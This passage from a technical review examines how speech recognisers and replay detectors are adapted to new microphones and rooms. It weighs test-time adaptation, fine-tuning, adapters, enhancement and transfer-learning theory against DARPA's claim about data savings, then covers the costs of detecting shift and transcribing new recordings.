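Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, applied this to Whisper, which writes its transcript one fragment at a time. Earlier methods for such models usually took the single most likely transcript and made each choice in it more certain. Huang and colleagues show that this is only half of the correct calculation. If π(y) is the probability of transcript y, and Ĥ(y) is the total entropy of the choices made in writing it, then the gradient, which determines how to change the weights, is

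∇H = E[Ĥ(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

E is the average over transcripts drawn from the model. The first term, which the earlier methods left out, shifts probability towards transcripts whose choices were already fairly certain. The second term makes the choices within each transcript more certain.

For each utterance, the team's best version generates 16 likely transcripts, adjusts a small set of weights that rescale the model's internal values, and repeats this ten times. It then transcribes the utterance and restores the original weights. On speech with ten kinds of noise at 10 dB, it lowered the average WER of Whisper-base from 22.5% to 19.2%, while the older approach lowered it only to 21.9%. On speakers with a Spanish accent, it lowered the WER from 18.3% to 15.2%, while the older approach raised it to 19.5%.

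Some of that gain comes from considering 16 transcripts rather than from changing the model. In Gaussian noise (a steady hiss), choosing the best of several transcripts without adapting the model lowered the WER from 27.4% to 24.7%, and adaptation lowered it further to 23.2%. Adaptation beat this simpler search by 1.2 to 1.8 points in five of six test conditions and lost by 1.1 points in the sixth. With the large version of Whisper, adaptation reduced the WER in Gaussian noise from 8.5% to 7.6%.

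Restoring the weights after each utterance keeps mistakes from building up, but it discards anything useful the model has learned about the room. *E-BATS* (Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that reset with methods that don't, using a version of Wav2Vec with a CTC decoder. On Common Voice, a collection with many speakers, accents and devices, the unadapted model had a WER of 36.8%. A method that reset after each utterance lowered this to 31.5%, while a version that carried its changes forward raised it to 135.0%, which means it produced many words nobody had said.

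Minimising entropy can also lead a model to a useless answer. A CTC decoder has a "blank" output for moments when it should write nothing, and a model that predicts blank everywhere with complete certainty has an entropy of zero but produces an empty transcript. On recordings that switched between buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets, the unadapted model had a WER of 34.2%. Minimising entropy alone, without smoothing the changes across utterances, raised it to 49.6%. When Dong and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's internal averages away from those of the original training speech, the WER fell to 25.5%. The device has to store the training averages but not the training recordings.

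The full method adds one small set of numbers to the internal values of every frame and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It finds these numbers by testing 50 candidates at a time and keeping the best. On recordings of about 30 seconds, it needs less than 2 GB of graphics memory, while four competing methods that calculate gradients need 6 to 12 GB. But the repeated search adds delay, so the method may be too slow for live captions. The benefit was also smaller for HuBERT, a stronger pretrained model. Its word error rate fell from 21.4% to 20.1% on Common Voice and rose slightly on recorded talks.

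Several safeguards limit the damage from confident errors. One is to adapt only on predictions above a confidence threshold. In *SLM-TTA* (2025), adaptation without a threshold first lowered the WER from 5.83% to 5.23%, but further steps raised it to 5.49%. With a threshold of 0.8, the WER kept falling and reached 4.99%. Another is to generate the pseudo-labels with a slowly changing copy of the model, so that one bad utterance has little effect on the next. Even so, without labels a device can't measure whether its latest adaptation helped.

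### With labelled recordings

Human transcripts provide that check and also let a developer correct mistakes that every available recogniser makes. Full fine-tuning on transcribed recordings can change any of the model's weights, so it produces a complete new copy of the model. In the replay experiment described earlier, the copy of DeepSpeech2 fine-tuned on the Matrix Voice made about half as many errors on that device as the other copies.

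The main risk is overfitting. A large model can memorise a small set of recordings, including the voices and phrases in it, and improve on those recordings without improving on others from the same device. A developer should therefore test it on recordings of different people made with that device.

Retraining only part of a system can save computation. *Three ways to adapt a CTS recognizer to unseen reverberated speech* (Karafiát, Grézl and colleagues, 2015) tested this for the ASpIRE competition. The team had 1,800 hours of telephone conversations for training. Their recogniser used two networks to extract features and a statistical model to turn those features into words. They simulated room speech from the telephone recordings, then compared retraining everything with retraining only the first network. They also trained a separate network to clean the signal.

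| What changed | WER on room speech |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.3% |
| Signal cleaning added | 37.9% |
| First network retrained | 38.2% |
| Signal cleaning added and first network retrained | 36.7% |
| Whole recogniser retrained | 35.6% |

Together, cleaning the signal and retraining the first network gave over four fifths of the benefit of retraining everything. This suggests that much of an acoustic change can be handled near the input, without altering how the system forms words. However, the comparison slightly favours these two partial methods, because their training data included noises from the test recordings, which the competition allowed, while the data for full retraining did not.

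**Low-rank adapters** are the common modern way to train only a small number of values. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If W is 1,280 by 1,280, it contains 1,638,400 weights. At rank 8, A is 8 by 1,280 and B is 1,280 by 8. Together they contain 2 × 8 × 1,280 = 20,480 values, or 1.25% as many. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the layer's output. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

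Training methods usually store several extra numbers for every value they change, so an adapter, which changes far fewer values, saves a lot of memory. A company can also keep one large model and a small adapter for each device. After training, the company can add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs at its original speed. But the adapter can correct each layer's output in only eight independent directions, which may be too few for a large change. Training it still requires transcripts, and each training step still has to run the recordings through the whole model. An adapter therefore reduces the computing cost in DARPA's claim more than the labelling cost.

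### Repairing the signal instead of the model

A developer can also leave the recogniser unchanged and try to repair its input, much as Lens does by changing a camera's exposure. A typical speech enhancer is a neural network that calculates a mask, which is a number for every frequency in every frame. Multiplying the recording by the mask weakens the parts that the network classifies as noise. Training such a network usually requires pairs of clean and damaged recordings, but no transcripts.

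Enhancement helped the recognisers of Tang and colleagues and of Karafiát and colleagues, which had trained only on relatively clean speech, but it can harm recognisers that have already trained on noisy speech. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added noise to 500 mock medical consultations and transcribed them with four recognisers, before and after applying an enhancer called MetricGAN+. Enhancement increased WER in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The version of WER they used ignores differences such as "5mg" and "five milligrams".

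Enhancement raised Whisper large-v3's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8% on speech with hospital noise at 10 dB. Even without added noise, it raised the error rates of all four recognisers by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The enhancer was trained to raise scores for sound quality, which are only moderately related to recognition accuracy, and Whisper's training data probably included little speech with the distortions that this enhancer adds.

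The study comes from a company that makes one of the four recognisers, and it tested only one enhancer, on artificially added noise. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that another tool, SAM-Audio, can also make Whisper's transcripts worse. But the noise-reduction network that Milo and colleagues trained on realistic rooms lowered the WER.

An enhancer also has to target the distortion that causes the errors. Tang and colleagues trained one to remove simulated reverberation, and it lowered the WER on simulated test speech from 59.3% to 53.1%. It made almost no difference on speech from the real distant microphone (70.3% and 70.0%), which suggests that simple reverberation was not the main cause of those errors.

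Real pairs of close and distant recordings avoid the gap between simulation and reality, but they are hard to use. *Generating Training Targets for Real-World Speech Enhancement via Close-to-Distant Microphone Projection* (Nakatani, Ikeshita and colleagues, 2026) uses CHiME-6's dinner-party recordings, which pair worn microphones with distant ones. Training an enhancer to reproduce the worn microphones' signals directly gave an error rate of 63.2%, because those signals contain other people's voices and don't line up with the distant ones. The paper instead estimates what the distant microphones would have recorded from each speaker alone, and trains the enhancer on that.

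On similar dinner parties, the error rate was 25.1% with the new enhancer and 26.3% with a strong signal-processing method that requires no training. On a wider set of four recording collections, the enhancer was slightly worse on average, at 26.0% against 25.6%. The loss came from one collection, Mixer 6, where errors rose from 16.2% to 18.9%. Relying on an enhancer to protect the recogniser therefore doesn't solve distribution shift, because the enhancer is also a trained model and has the same weakness.

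If a developer wants to keep an enhancer, retraining the recogniser on enhanced speech can reduce the harm. Karafiát and colleagues lowered the WER from 37.9% to 36.7% by doing this with their first network. It can be easier to turn off enhancement, including the device's own noise suppression, which may be the cause of a new device's poor results.

### Forgetting the old conditions

Fine-tuning improves a model's accuracy on the new data, but the training loss has no term that preserves its accuracy on the old data. Machine learning researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy forgetting. Forgetting only matters if the old microphone is still in use and one model has to serve both.

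A network can often handle both conditions if its training data include both. Tang and colleagues trained one recogniser only on distant speech, and its word error rate on headset speech was 39.2%. Another, trained on both kinds of speech, did as well on headset speech as one trained on headset speech alone, and slightly better on distant speech than the first. All the recognisers were trained from scratch, so the first had no earlier ability to lose, but the result shows that a network can do well in one condition without doing worse in the other.

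The simplest remedy is to mix some of the old recordings into the fine-tuning data. Couvreur and colleagues used half close speech and half simulated distant speech. Accuracy on digit strings recorded by a distant microphone in a noisy office rose from 34.8% to 43.6%, while accuracy on close speech fell only from 98.9% to 98.7%. Karafiát and colleagues also found it useful to keep clean speech in the data when they retrained their first network.

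Users of a public model often don't have its original training data. They can substitute another varied collection, or have the old model transcribe general recordings and train the new one to give the same output. Another option is to penalise changes to the weights:

loss = loss on new data + λ · Σ F_i · (w_i − w_i,old)²

Here w_i is a weight, w_i,old is its value before fine-tuning, and F_i is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. The developer chooses λ, which must be large enough to keep the model from forgetting the old task but small enough to let it adapt. Averaging the weights of the old and new models after training takes less computation, and the developer can test several proportions on recordings from both devices.

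An adapter is a more complete safeguard because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching it off restores the old model exactly, but while it is on, the model can still do worse on the old device. The system therefore has to identify which device is in use. A phone app can usually look this up, but a service that transcribes telephone calls may have to infer it from the audio alone.

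## How much new data adaptation needs

After a change of microphone or room, a developer can keep the old model and collect new data to adapt it, or discard it and train another. To compare the two, choose an error rate that the model must reach in the target domain. Let n_adapt be the number of labelled target examples that the old model needs to reach it, and n_new the number that building a new model takes. DARPA's claim is then that the ratio

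n_adapt / n_new

is close to 1. A ratio of 0.001 would mean that adaptation takes a thousandth of the data.

The answer depends on which of the two meanings of "from scratch" described earlier applies. Suppose a team can adapt a wake-phrase detector to a new microphone with 30 minutes of labelled recordings, and could train a small new detector on 40 minutes of such recordings and no other data. The ratio is 0.75, so DARPA's claim is about right. If the product uses Whisper instead and "from scratch" includes pretraining, the 30 minutes must be compared with the 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper. The ratio is then less than a millionth, and DARPA's claim is far off.

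For a developer deciding how to handle a new microphone, the more useful comparison leaves out the pretraining and sets the adapted model against one trained only on target data. The developer would never repeat the pretraining, because the pretrained model is free to download. This comparison is useful only if both models reach the same error rate, and the model trained only on target data may never do so, however much data it gets.

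### What old data are worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, give an exchange rate between old and new data. The best excess error that any method can guarantee in the target domain is of the order of

(n_source^(1/ρ) + n_target)^(−1/(2−β))

- **Excess error** is the model's error rate minus the lowest error rate that any model of the same design could have.
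- **n_source and n_target** are the numbers of labelled examples from each domain.
- **ρ**, the transfer exponent, describes how well a low source error guarantees a low target error. For every model of the design, the excess target error is at most a constant times the excess source error to the power 1/ρ. If the constant is 1 and the excess source error is 1%, the excess target error is at most 1% when ρ is 1, but can be 10% when ρ is 2.
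- **β** runs from 0 to 1 and describes how noisy the labels are. When β is 1, the noise is low and error falls in proportion to 1/n. In the worst case, β is 0 and error falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

The result applies to tasks with two possible answers. It assumes that the same model is the best of its design in both domains, that the same β holds in both, and that the design has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible way. It also leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

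In this formula, n_source old examples are as useful as n_source^(1/ρ) new ones. The table shows the result for a developer who has a million old examples and would need 10,000 new ones without them.

| ρ | Value of a million source examples, in target examples | Target examples still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 9,900 |

At ρ = 3, adaptation takes 99% as much new data as starting again, which is what DARPA described. Collecting more old data would barely help. Doubling it to two million examples makes it equivalent to 126 new examples instead of 100, and it would take a trillion old examples to replace all 10,000 new ones.

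A large ρ can arise when the source data contain few borderline cases. Suppose a model classifies sounds by whether a single number is above or below a threshold, and the labels are always right. The examples nearest the threshold determine how precisely the model can place it. If target inputs are spread evenly, the nearest of n examples is typically about 1/n away. If source inputs are rare just above the threshold, so that the share within a distance t is t² instead of t, the nearest of n source examples is about 1/√n away. A million source examples then locate the threshold to within 0.001, as a thousand target examples would, so ρ = 2. If the share is t³, a million source examples locate it only to within 0.01, as a hundred target examples would.

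Something similar could happen with speech. Most sounds are easy to tell apart in recordings from a close microphone, but a distant microphone produces many borderline cases that those recordings hardly cover.

Transfer in the opposite direction can be much easier. In the threshold example, evenly spread data cover the borderline region well, so ρ is 1 when those data are the source. The replay experiment was similarly one-sided. The recogniser trained on the Matrix Voice did well on the Shure microphone, but the one trained on the Shure did not do well on the Matrix Voice. A symmetric measure of distance between two devices can't represent this difference between directions.

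The transfer exponent ρ is also less pessimistic than the divergence in the classic bound. If source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, target inputs evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct threshold is 0.5, the divergence suggests that the target error could stay as high as 25% however much source data there is. But half of the source examples fall within the target's range, so each source example is worth about half a target example, and ρ is 1.

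Old data can even be worth more than new data, which corresponds to ρ below 1. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives the example of controlled laboratory recordings used to prepare for noisy real-world ones. The laboratory data can be worth more if they have cleaner labels or more cases close to the decision boundary.

The same paper proves that a method using only the more informative data set can do nearly as well as one using both. This follows from the formula, because the sum of two numbers is never more than twice the larger one. But it is hard to tell which set is more informative. Training one model on each set and comparing them on held-back target examples can lose much of the advantage of a large source set. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead choose the model with the lowest target error among those with a low source error, which is close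 to the best possible without knowing ρ. They describe their procedures as theoretical.

A company may have old recordings from hundreds of devices. If the labels are noisy and each device supplies only a few examples, no method can guarantee that adding more devices helps, even when one model is best for all of them. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that ranking the devices by how well their data transfer to the new device makes such a guarantee possible. If the labels have little noise, pooling all the data is already close to the best possible method.

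### When the best model changes

If the best model for the old device isn't the best one for the new device, data from the old device alone can't remove the difference in error. Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula then needs an extra term, equal to the excess error of the old device's best model on the new device.

Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning with Linear and One-hidden Layer*, studied this case for models that predict numbers. The correct weights for the two domains differ by a distance Δ. For a linear model, they call this distance large if

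Δ² ≥ 0.69 · σ² · D / n_target

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and D is roughly the number of weights to learn. When the distance is large, no method can guarantee an error, beyond the label noise, below a constant times σ²·D/n_target. The number of source examples doesn't appear in this limit, so even unlimited old data can't get past it.

The cutoff falls as n_target grows, so the same difference between two devices can count as small with a hundred new examples and large with a hundred thousand. Old data can replace most of the new data needed for a rough model but almost none of what a very accurate one needs, so the ratio in DARPA's claim depends on how accurate the model has to be.

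It's unclear how far this applies to a new microphone. Tang and colleagues found that one recogniser can be close to the best for both headset and distant speech. But the theory gives no value of ρ or Δ for a particular device, and both describe worst cases, so finding out how much data a real model needs takes an experiment.

### Scaling laws for transfer

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI measured how much new data pretraining can replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models of many sizes on 24 billion characters of English text, then fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much extra Python a model without pretraining would have needed to predict code equally well. They call this the effective data transferred,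 D_T, and it follows the formula

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode words and their positions. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. This β is unrelated to the one that describes label noise.

For example, a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, matched one trained from scratch on roughly 300 million. That makes the ratio in DARPA's claim about 0.001, even without counting the pretraining text. The fitted formula gives about 140 million characters for the same case, so it is off by roughly a factor of two here.

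Because α is well below 1, the saving shrinks with more new data. By the formula, fine-tuning the same model on 100 times as much Python, 30 million characters, would match training from scratch on about 12 times that amount. The new data would be about 8.5% of what training from scratch needs, up from 0.2%. The formula holds only when data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what a model needs to come within 1% of its best possible performance.

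A larger model also makes better use of a small data set. Making the model ten times as large helped about as much as collecting 100 times as much fine-tuning data. Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages also helped. At 300,000 characters of Python, the fitted values imply that this change almost quadrupled the amount of transferred data.

Pretraining can also make the final model worse. With more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, models with one million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained and then fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the amount of data beyond which extra examples stop helping. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining can leave the weights in a state from which they can't adapt well. If so, adding more data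 would not make fine-tuning as good as training from scratch. They add that better tuning might have avoided the problem and that large models may behave differently.

The experiments are also relevant to DARPA's claim about time and energy. Fine-tuning took between a fifth and a half as many passes through the data as training from scratch when the data set was small, and about as many when it was large. A developer with a lot of new data may therefore save little computing by starting from an existing model, even if someone else has already done the pretraining.

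### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues tested only one pair of domains and didn't vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did both at the research organisation Epoch AI, using a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. He took 15 copies of it, saved at different points during pretraining, and fine-tuned each on subsets of five data sets. The formula comes from work by Mikami and colleagues (2021) on transfer from synthetic to real images:

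L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on new data after fine-tuning, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of both kinds. A, α and β are fitted constants, with different values from those in the 2021 formula. As p grows, A·p^(−α) approaches zero but G, the transfer gap, stays the same, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce the loss further.

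The last column below is calculated from the formula. With pretraining held fixed, halving the part of the loss above E takes 2^(1/β) times as much fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | β | Extra data needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 0.123 | 280 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 250 times |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 80 times |
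| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 20 times |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 130,000 times |

These factors are extrapolations, since the largest fine-tuning sets were only 110 times the size of the smallest. The factor for mathematics is also very uncertain because β is close to zero. Still, the factors suggest that the last improvements can need far more data than the first.

For the invented biographies, unlimited further pretraining would remove less than 2% of the loss above E. At the end of pretraining, after 143,000 steps, that loss is 2.57, of which A·p^(−α) accounts for about 0.05 by the formula.

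The gap is a poor measure of how different two domains look. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, although the model was pretrained mostly on text. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high E, which means it contains little structure for any model to learn. The company emails were in the pretraining data, yet their gap is larger than that of the mathematics papers, which were published afterwards.

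The two formulas also differ on how savings change with scale. In Barnett's, pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the amount of fine-tuning data, f, by a constant factor. If the loss without pretraining is C·f^(−β) + E, setting the two losses equal makes that factor (C / (A·p^(−α) + G))^(1/β), which doesn't depend on f. In the 2021 formula, the factor falls as the fine-tuning data set grows. A developer who saved 90% of the labels in a small trial therefore can't assume the same saving in a large project.

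Barnett tested only one model size, so he couldn't check his suggestion that the gap shrinks as models grow. He cites *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Biao Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which found in experiments on bilingual language models that a larger model helped fine-tuning more than extra pretraining data did. These language-model studies all used text, and moving from English to Python is a much bigger change than switching microphones, so the savings may differ in size for speech.

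### Ten minutes for a new device

*Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection* comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the microphone. Three devices, with four, six and seven microphones, recorded the same live and replayed speech at the same time in one room. The words, talkers and room are therefore the same for every device, although one device also had a lower sampling rate.

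On an unfamiliar device, detectors mostly did no better than guessing, even when they combined several microphones. One exception was a detector trained on four microphones of the first device, which beat chance on the second. (The paper's discussion of single microphones reverses its own terms. It uses "inter-device" for two microphones in one device and "intra-device" for microphones in different devices.)

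The researchers then fine-tuned the detectors with 30 seconds to 50 minutes of audio from the new device. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly accepts replays as often as it wrongly rejects live speech. With ten minutes of audio, the fine-tuned detectors matched one trained only on the new device, whether they used one, two, three or four microphones.

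Ten minutes is little data, but the ratio in DARPA's claim is unknown because the paper doesn't state how much audio the comparison detector trained on. The ratio would be 0.2 if that detector needed 50 minutes to reach that level, but if 12 minutes were enough, it would be above 0.8 and the experiment would support DARPA's claim. The researchers would have to train detectors from scratch on the same range of audio amounts to find the ratio.

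The recordings also took little work to label. Each needs only one label, "live" or "replayed", and the detector analyses only the first second. If the ten minutes include only those first seconds, they amount to about 600 labels. Transcribing ten minutes of speech takes much more work. A real deployment would probably need more recordings too, because its rooms and talkers would differ from those in the old data.

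### Fifty sentences for a new task

*SpeakPay* (Subedi, 2026) measures how speech recognition performance varies with the amount of adaptation data, though acoustics is only a small part of the change. Subedi collected 403 spoken Nepali commands for a payment app, such as requests to send money, and used 303 for training. He trained low-rank adapters for Whisper large-v2 on increasing numbers of these training commands and tested each adapter on 60 other commands. A transaction counts as successful if the app extracts the right type of request, amount and recipient from the transcript.

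| Training commands | WER | Successful transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130.0% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 73.9% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 51.7% | 28.3% |
| 200 | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 54.1% | 38.3% |
| All | 43.1% | 33.3% |

The first 50 commands reduced the error by 56 points and the next 50 reduced it by 16. After that, the curve is too noisy to read closely. Subedi labels the last row as 403 commands, but his training set has only 303. If the row refers to that set, WER fell 11 points with three extra commands, and random variation between training runs is a far more likely cause than the added data. If the row does include all 403, the model trained on the test commands and the result isn't valid.

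Most of the improvement came from adapting to Nepali, which Whisper transcribed badly, and to payment vocabulary and the required number format, rather than to microphones. Another version of Whisper, fine-tuned on general Nepali speech, wrote every number in words, so none of its numbers counted as correct.

Subedi also altered the test audio to simulate acoustic changes. Limiting it to the frequencies of a phone call raised the adapted model's error rate by 4 points, and mild reverberation raised it by 9. Both increases are small compared with the 87 points that adaptation removed. The collection doesn't identify speakers, so the same people may appear in both the training and test recordings.

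Subedi didn't train a recogniser from scratch for comparison, but 303 short commands are almost certainly too few to train one for Nepali. Only the pretrained model made a partly working product possible, and the ratio in DARPA's claim must be far below 1 in this case. Adapting with 50 or 100 examples produced a large gain, but the system still completed only about a third of transactions, too few for a dependable product.

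### When an hour of data makes a model worse

A recogniser that already works well has less to gain from adaptation. In *SURE-Tagger*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on about one hour of audio, chosen in different ways from 10,000 recordings in ten collections. They tested it on 1,000 other recordings from the same collections and repeated each method with three random draws.

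| How the team chose the hour | Mean error rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.50% |
| At random | 6.17% |
| From free-form captions, using errors on the candidate recordings | 6.17% |
| From free-form captions, using errors on the test recordings | 6.83% |
| From SURE-Tagger's labels, using errors on the candidate recordings | 4.71% |
| From SURE-Tagger's labels, using errors on the test recordings | 4.96% |

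SURE-Tagger describes each recording in a fixed set of fields, such as the number of speakers, the noise level and the amount of reverberation. The selection method groups similar recordings and measures the recogniser's error rate in each group. A recording's chance of being picked is roughly proportional to the square of its group's error rate, so a recording from a group with a 20% error rate is about 16 times as likely to be picked as one from a group with a 5% error rate.

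Only selection with SURE-Tagger's labels lowered the error rate in all three runs. Training on a randomly chosen hour raised it by 0.67 points on average. Peng and colleagues don't establish why, but a recogniser already trained on far more varied audio can easily lose some of its general ability when it is trained further on a small sample. The same hour might have helped a weaker model, or one being adapted to a single new device instead of ten mixed collections.

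The one-hour figure also leaves out some of the labelling. The team trained on an hour of recordings but needed transcripts for many more to measure error rates for groups of recordings. One version chose its training data using errors on the test recordings, which a developer wouldn't normally do. Despite this advantage, it did slightly worse than the version that used the candidate recordings.

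### A curve for a new microphone

None of these experiments shows how a speech recogniser's error rate falls with more transcribed speech from a new microphone or room. Mathur and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 hours per microphone but didn't try smaller amounts. In the call-centre study, the vocabulary and style had changed along with the sound.

A researcher could produce such a curve using the recordings from the replay experiment. They could fine-tune the copy of DeepSpeech2 trained on Shure recordings on ten minutes, one hour, ten hours and 100 hours of Matrix Voice speech, and train new recognisers from random weights on the same amounts. The amounts of speech the two approaches need to reach a WER of, say, 15% would be n_adapt and n_new for a change of microphone alone. Repeating each step with different random samples would show how much these amounts depend on which speech is sampled.

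The ratio would probably be low for a speech recogniser. A new recogniser needs many hours of speech to learn how a language's sounds correspond to its spelling, and that correspondence doesn't change with the microphone. Less of what a replay detector learns carries over, because the evidence it looks for is a change in the sound. DARPA used a speech recogniser as its example, but its claim may fit small detectors better.

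### Results from DARPA's programme

DARPA's final targets, given earlier, imply a ratio of 0.1 for image classifiers and 1 for object detection.

A synopsis that DARPA provided in March 2023, near the end of the work, restates the programme's aims, including adapting a model with tens to hundreds of labelled examples. It adds the aim of proving the limits of learning and adaptation, but contains no results. IBM's final report does give results, but it compares ways of adapting a model, which doesn't show how much data any of them saved over building a new one.

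## The costs beyond training: collecting, labelling, testing and approval

Labelling training data is only part of the cost of a sensor change. The company or hospital that runs the model also has to notice that accuracy has fallen, record data with the new device, test the adapted model and, in some fields, obtain a regulator's approval. Reusing the old model lowers the cost of some of these steps but not others.

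### Noticing the change

An operator who buys new microphones knows the signal may change, but a phone maker can alter its noise suppression in a software update without telling the company whose model processes the audio. The company can look for such changes by comparing recent inputs with older ones, which doesn't require labelled data.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement at a time, such as each recording's average log energy in one frequency band. For every possible value, software calculates the share of old recordings at or below it and the share of new ones, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has changed, this gap exceeds

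1.36 · √(1/n_old + 1/n_new)

only about 5% of the time, where n_old and n_new are the numbers of recordings. With 200 of each, the threshold is 0.136. A recogniser with 128 frequency bands needs 128 such tests, so on average about six bands would set off a false alarm even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold for each band prevents most false alarms but misses smaller changes.

A classifier trained to tell old recordings from new ones, like the one described earlier for estimating divergence, can check all the bands together for changes. If the inputs haven't changed, it has only about a one in twenty chance of exceeding 54% accuracy on 400 held-back recordings.

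Both tests can detect differences that the device didn't cause. If the new recordings come from different people, a classifier may distinguish them from the old ones by voice. Comparing recordings of the same people from before and after the change avoids this.

Neither test measures accuracy. In the replay experiment by Mathur and colleagues, the recogniser trained on the ReSpeaker lost only 0.15 points on the Nexus 6 but about 15 on the Matrix Voice. A classifier could probably tell all three devices apart easily, so it would flag the Nexus 6 and the Matrix Voice alike. With enough recordings, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

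Accuracy can also fall when the inputs look the same, for example when a client starts asking for every "um" and false start to be transcribed. A fault that affects few recordings is easy to miss. If 2% of calls come through a broken headset, a sample of 200 contains about four of them, too few to change the result of either test.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more direct approach is to predict the errors themselves. Rangappa and colleagues built a classifier to do this when choosing training data for their call-centre recognisers. It predicts whether a segment's WER is above 50% from one set of numbers that describes the segment's audio and another that describes its machine transcript. They trained it on meetings because their call-centre training data had no human transcripts. The last row of the table follows from the precision and recall they report.

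| | Meetings | Call-centre conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Segments classified correctly | 89% | 83% |
| Share of bad segments found | 73% | 48% |
| True share of bad segments | 28% | 24% |
| Share classified as bad | 24% | 16% |

The classifier's 83% accuracy is only seven percentage points above the 76% it would have scored by calling every call-centre segment good. It missed more than half of the bad segments and would have led an operator to underestimate their number by about a third. The classifier is also a trained model, so a change of domain reduces its accuracy just when the operator most needs it.

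Such estimates are still useful for choosing what to check. An operator who can transcribe only an hour of audio might take half from segments the classifier marks as bad and half at random, since only the random half gives an unbiased measure of the error rate.

### Recording with the new device

The most realistic data come from real users of the new device, but they are expensive to collect. *Reproducing On-Device Data Accurately for Private-by-Design Voice Control*, a paper from the speaker maker Sonos, describes a "brute force" method in which staff would visit thousands of homes, ask people to give commands from different places in the room, add noises at different volumes, repeat the commands, and transcribe everything by hand. They would have to do this again for each new device and language. Storing customers' own recordings would avoid the visits, but Sonos considers that too invasive.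 Sonos also advertises its product as private, so it has a commercial reason to prefer simulation.

A smart speaker's microphones also pick up the music it is playing. Software subtracts an estimate of that music before recognition, but some of it usually remains. Replacing the microphones changes both this leftover music and the recorded voice. Sonos can reproduce the leftover music by running the speaker's own playback and clean-up code on simulated sound, and it can use transcripts it already has. An outside developer without that code would need recordings from the finished device.

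**Replay** is a compromise between simulation and real users, and the existing transcripts still apply. In the experiment by Mathur and colleagues, a laptop told six devices to start recording, played a file, and waited for each device to confirm before playing the next. Playing all 106 hours of speech in each of three accents once took about 318 hours, or 13 days without a break. Six microphones recorded at once, and software then added three kinds of noise, producing about 7,600 hours of audio.

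Replay is most useful for quickly comparing microphones. Playing a 5.4-hour test set to the old and new microphones together takes one working day, and because both record the same words and talkers, any difference in error rate comes from the devices. Replay doesn't show how customers will hold the device or raise their voices in noise.

### Transcribing the recordings

New speech recordings need transcripts, and typing speed gives a rough lower limit on how long these take to produce. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, which take 3.75 hours to type at 40 words a minute. Transcribers also need time to replay unclear passages and check the result, so a reasonable planning figure is four to six hours of work per hour of clear speech. Transcribing people who talk over one another in a noisy room can take several times longer. These are estimates from arithmetic,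 and actual times will vary with the transcriber and the required style.

An old model can reduce this work by supplying a draft. Suppose an editor listens to the hour once and needs five seconds to correct each error:

| WER of the draft | Errors in an hour | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 1.6 hours |
| 10% | 900 | 2.3 hours |
| 25% | 2,250 | 4.1 hours |

At 25%, correcting the draft takes longer than typing the words from scratch. Drafts from the old model therefore save the most transcription work where the model is still accurate, and little or none where the new device has made it much less accurate.

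Drafts are also risky for test data. An editor may overlook a wrong word that fits the sentence, and the test then counts that mistake as correct for the model that produced the draft. It's safer to transcribe a test set without seeing any model's output.

According to DARPA, labelling proprietary or sensitive data can cost 100 times as much as labelling other data and take 50 times as long, because its owners often can't use crowdsourcing, in which many members of the public label data cheaply. DARPA's page on the programme and its 2018 call for proposals both give these figures in their introductions, without a source, an example or a breakdown.

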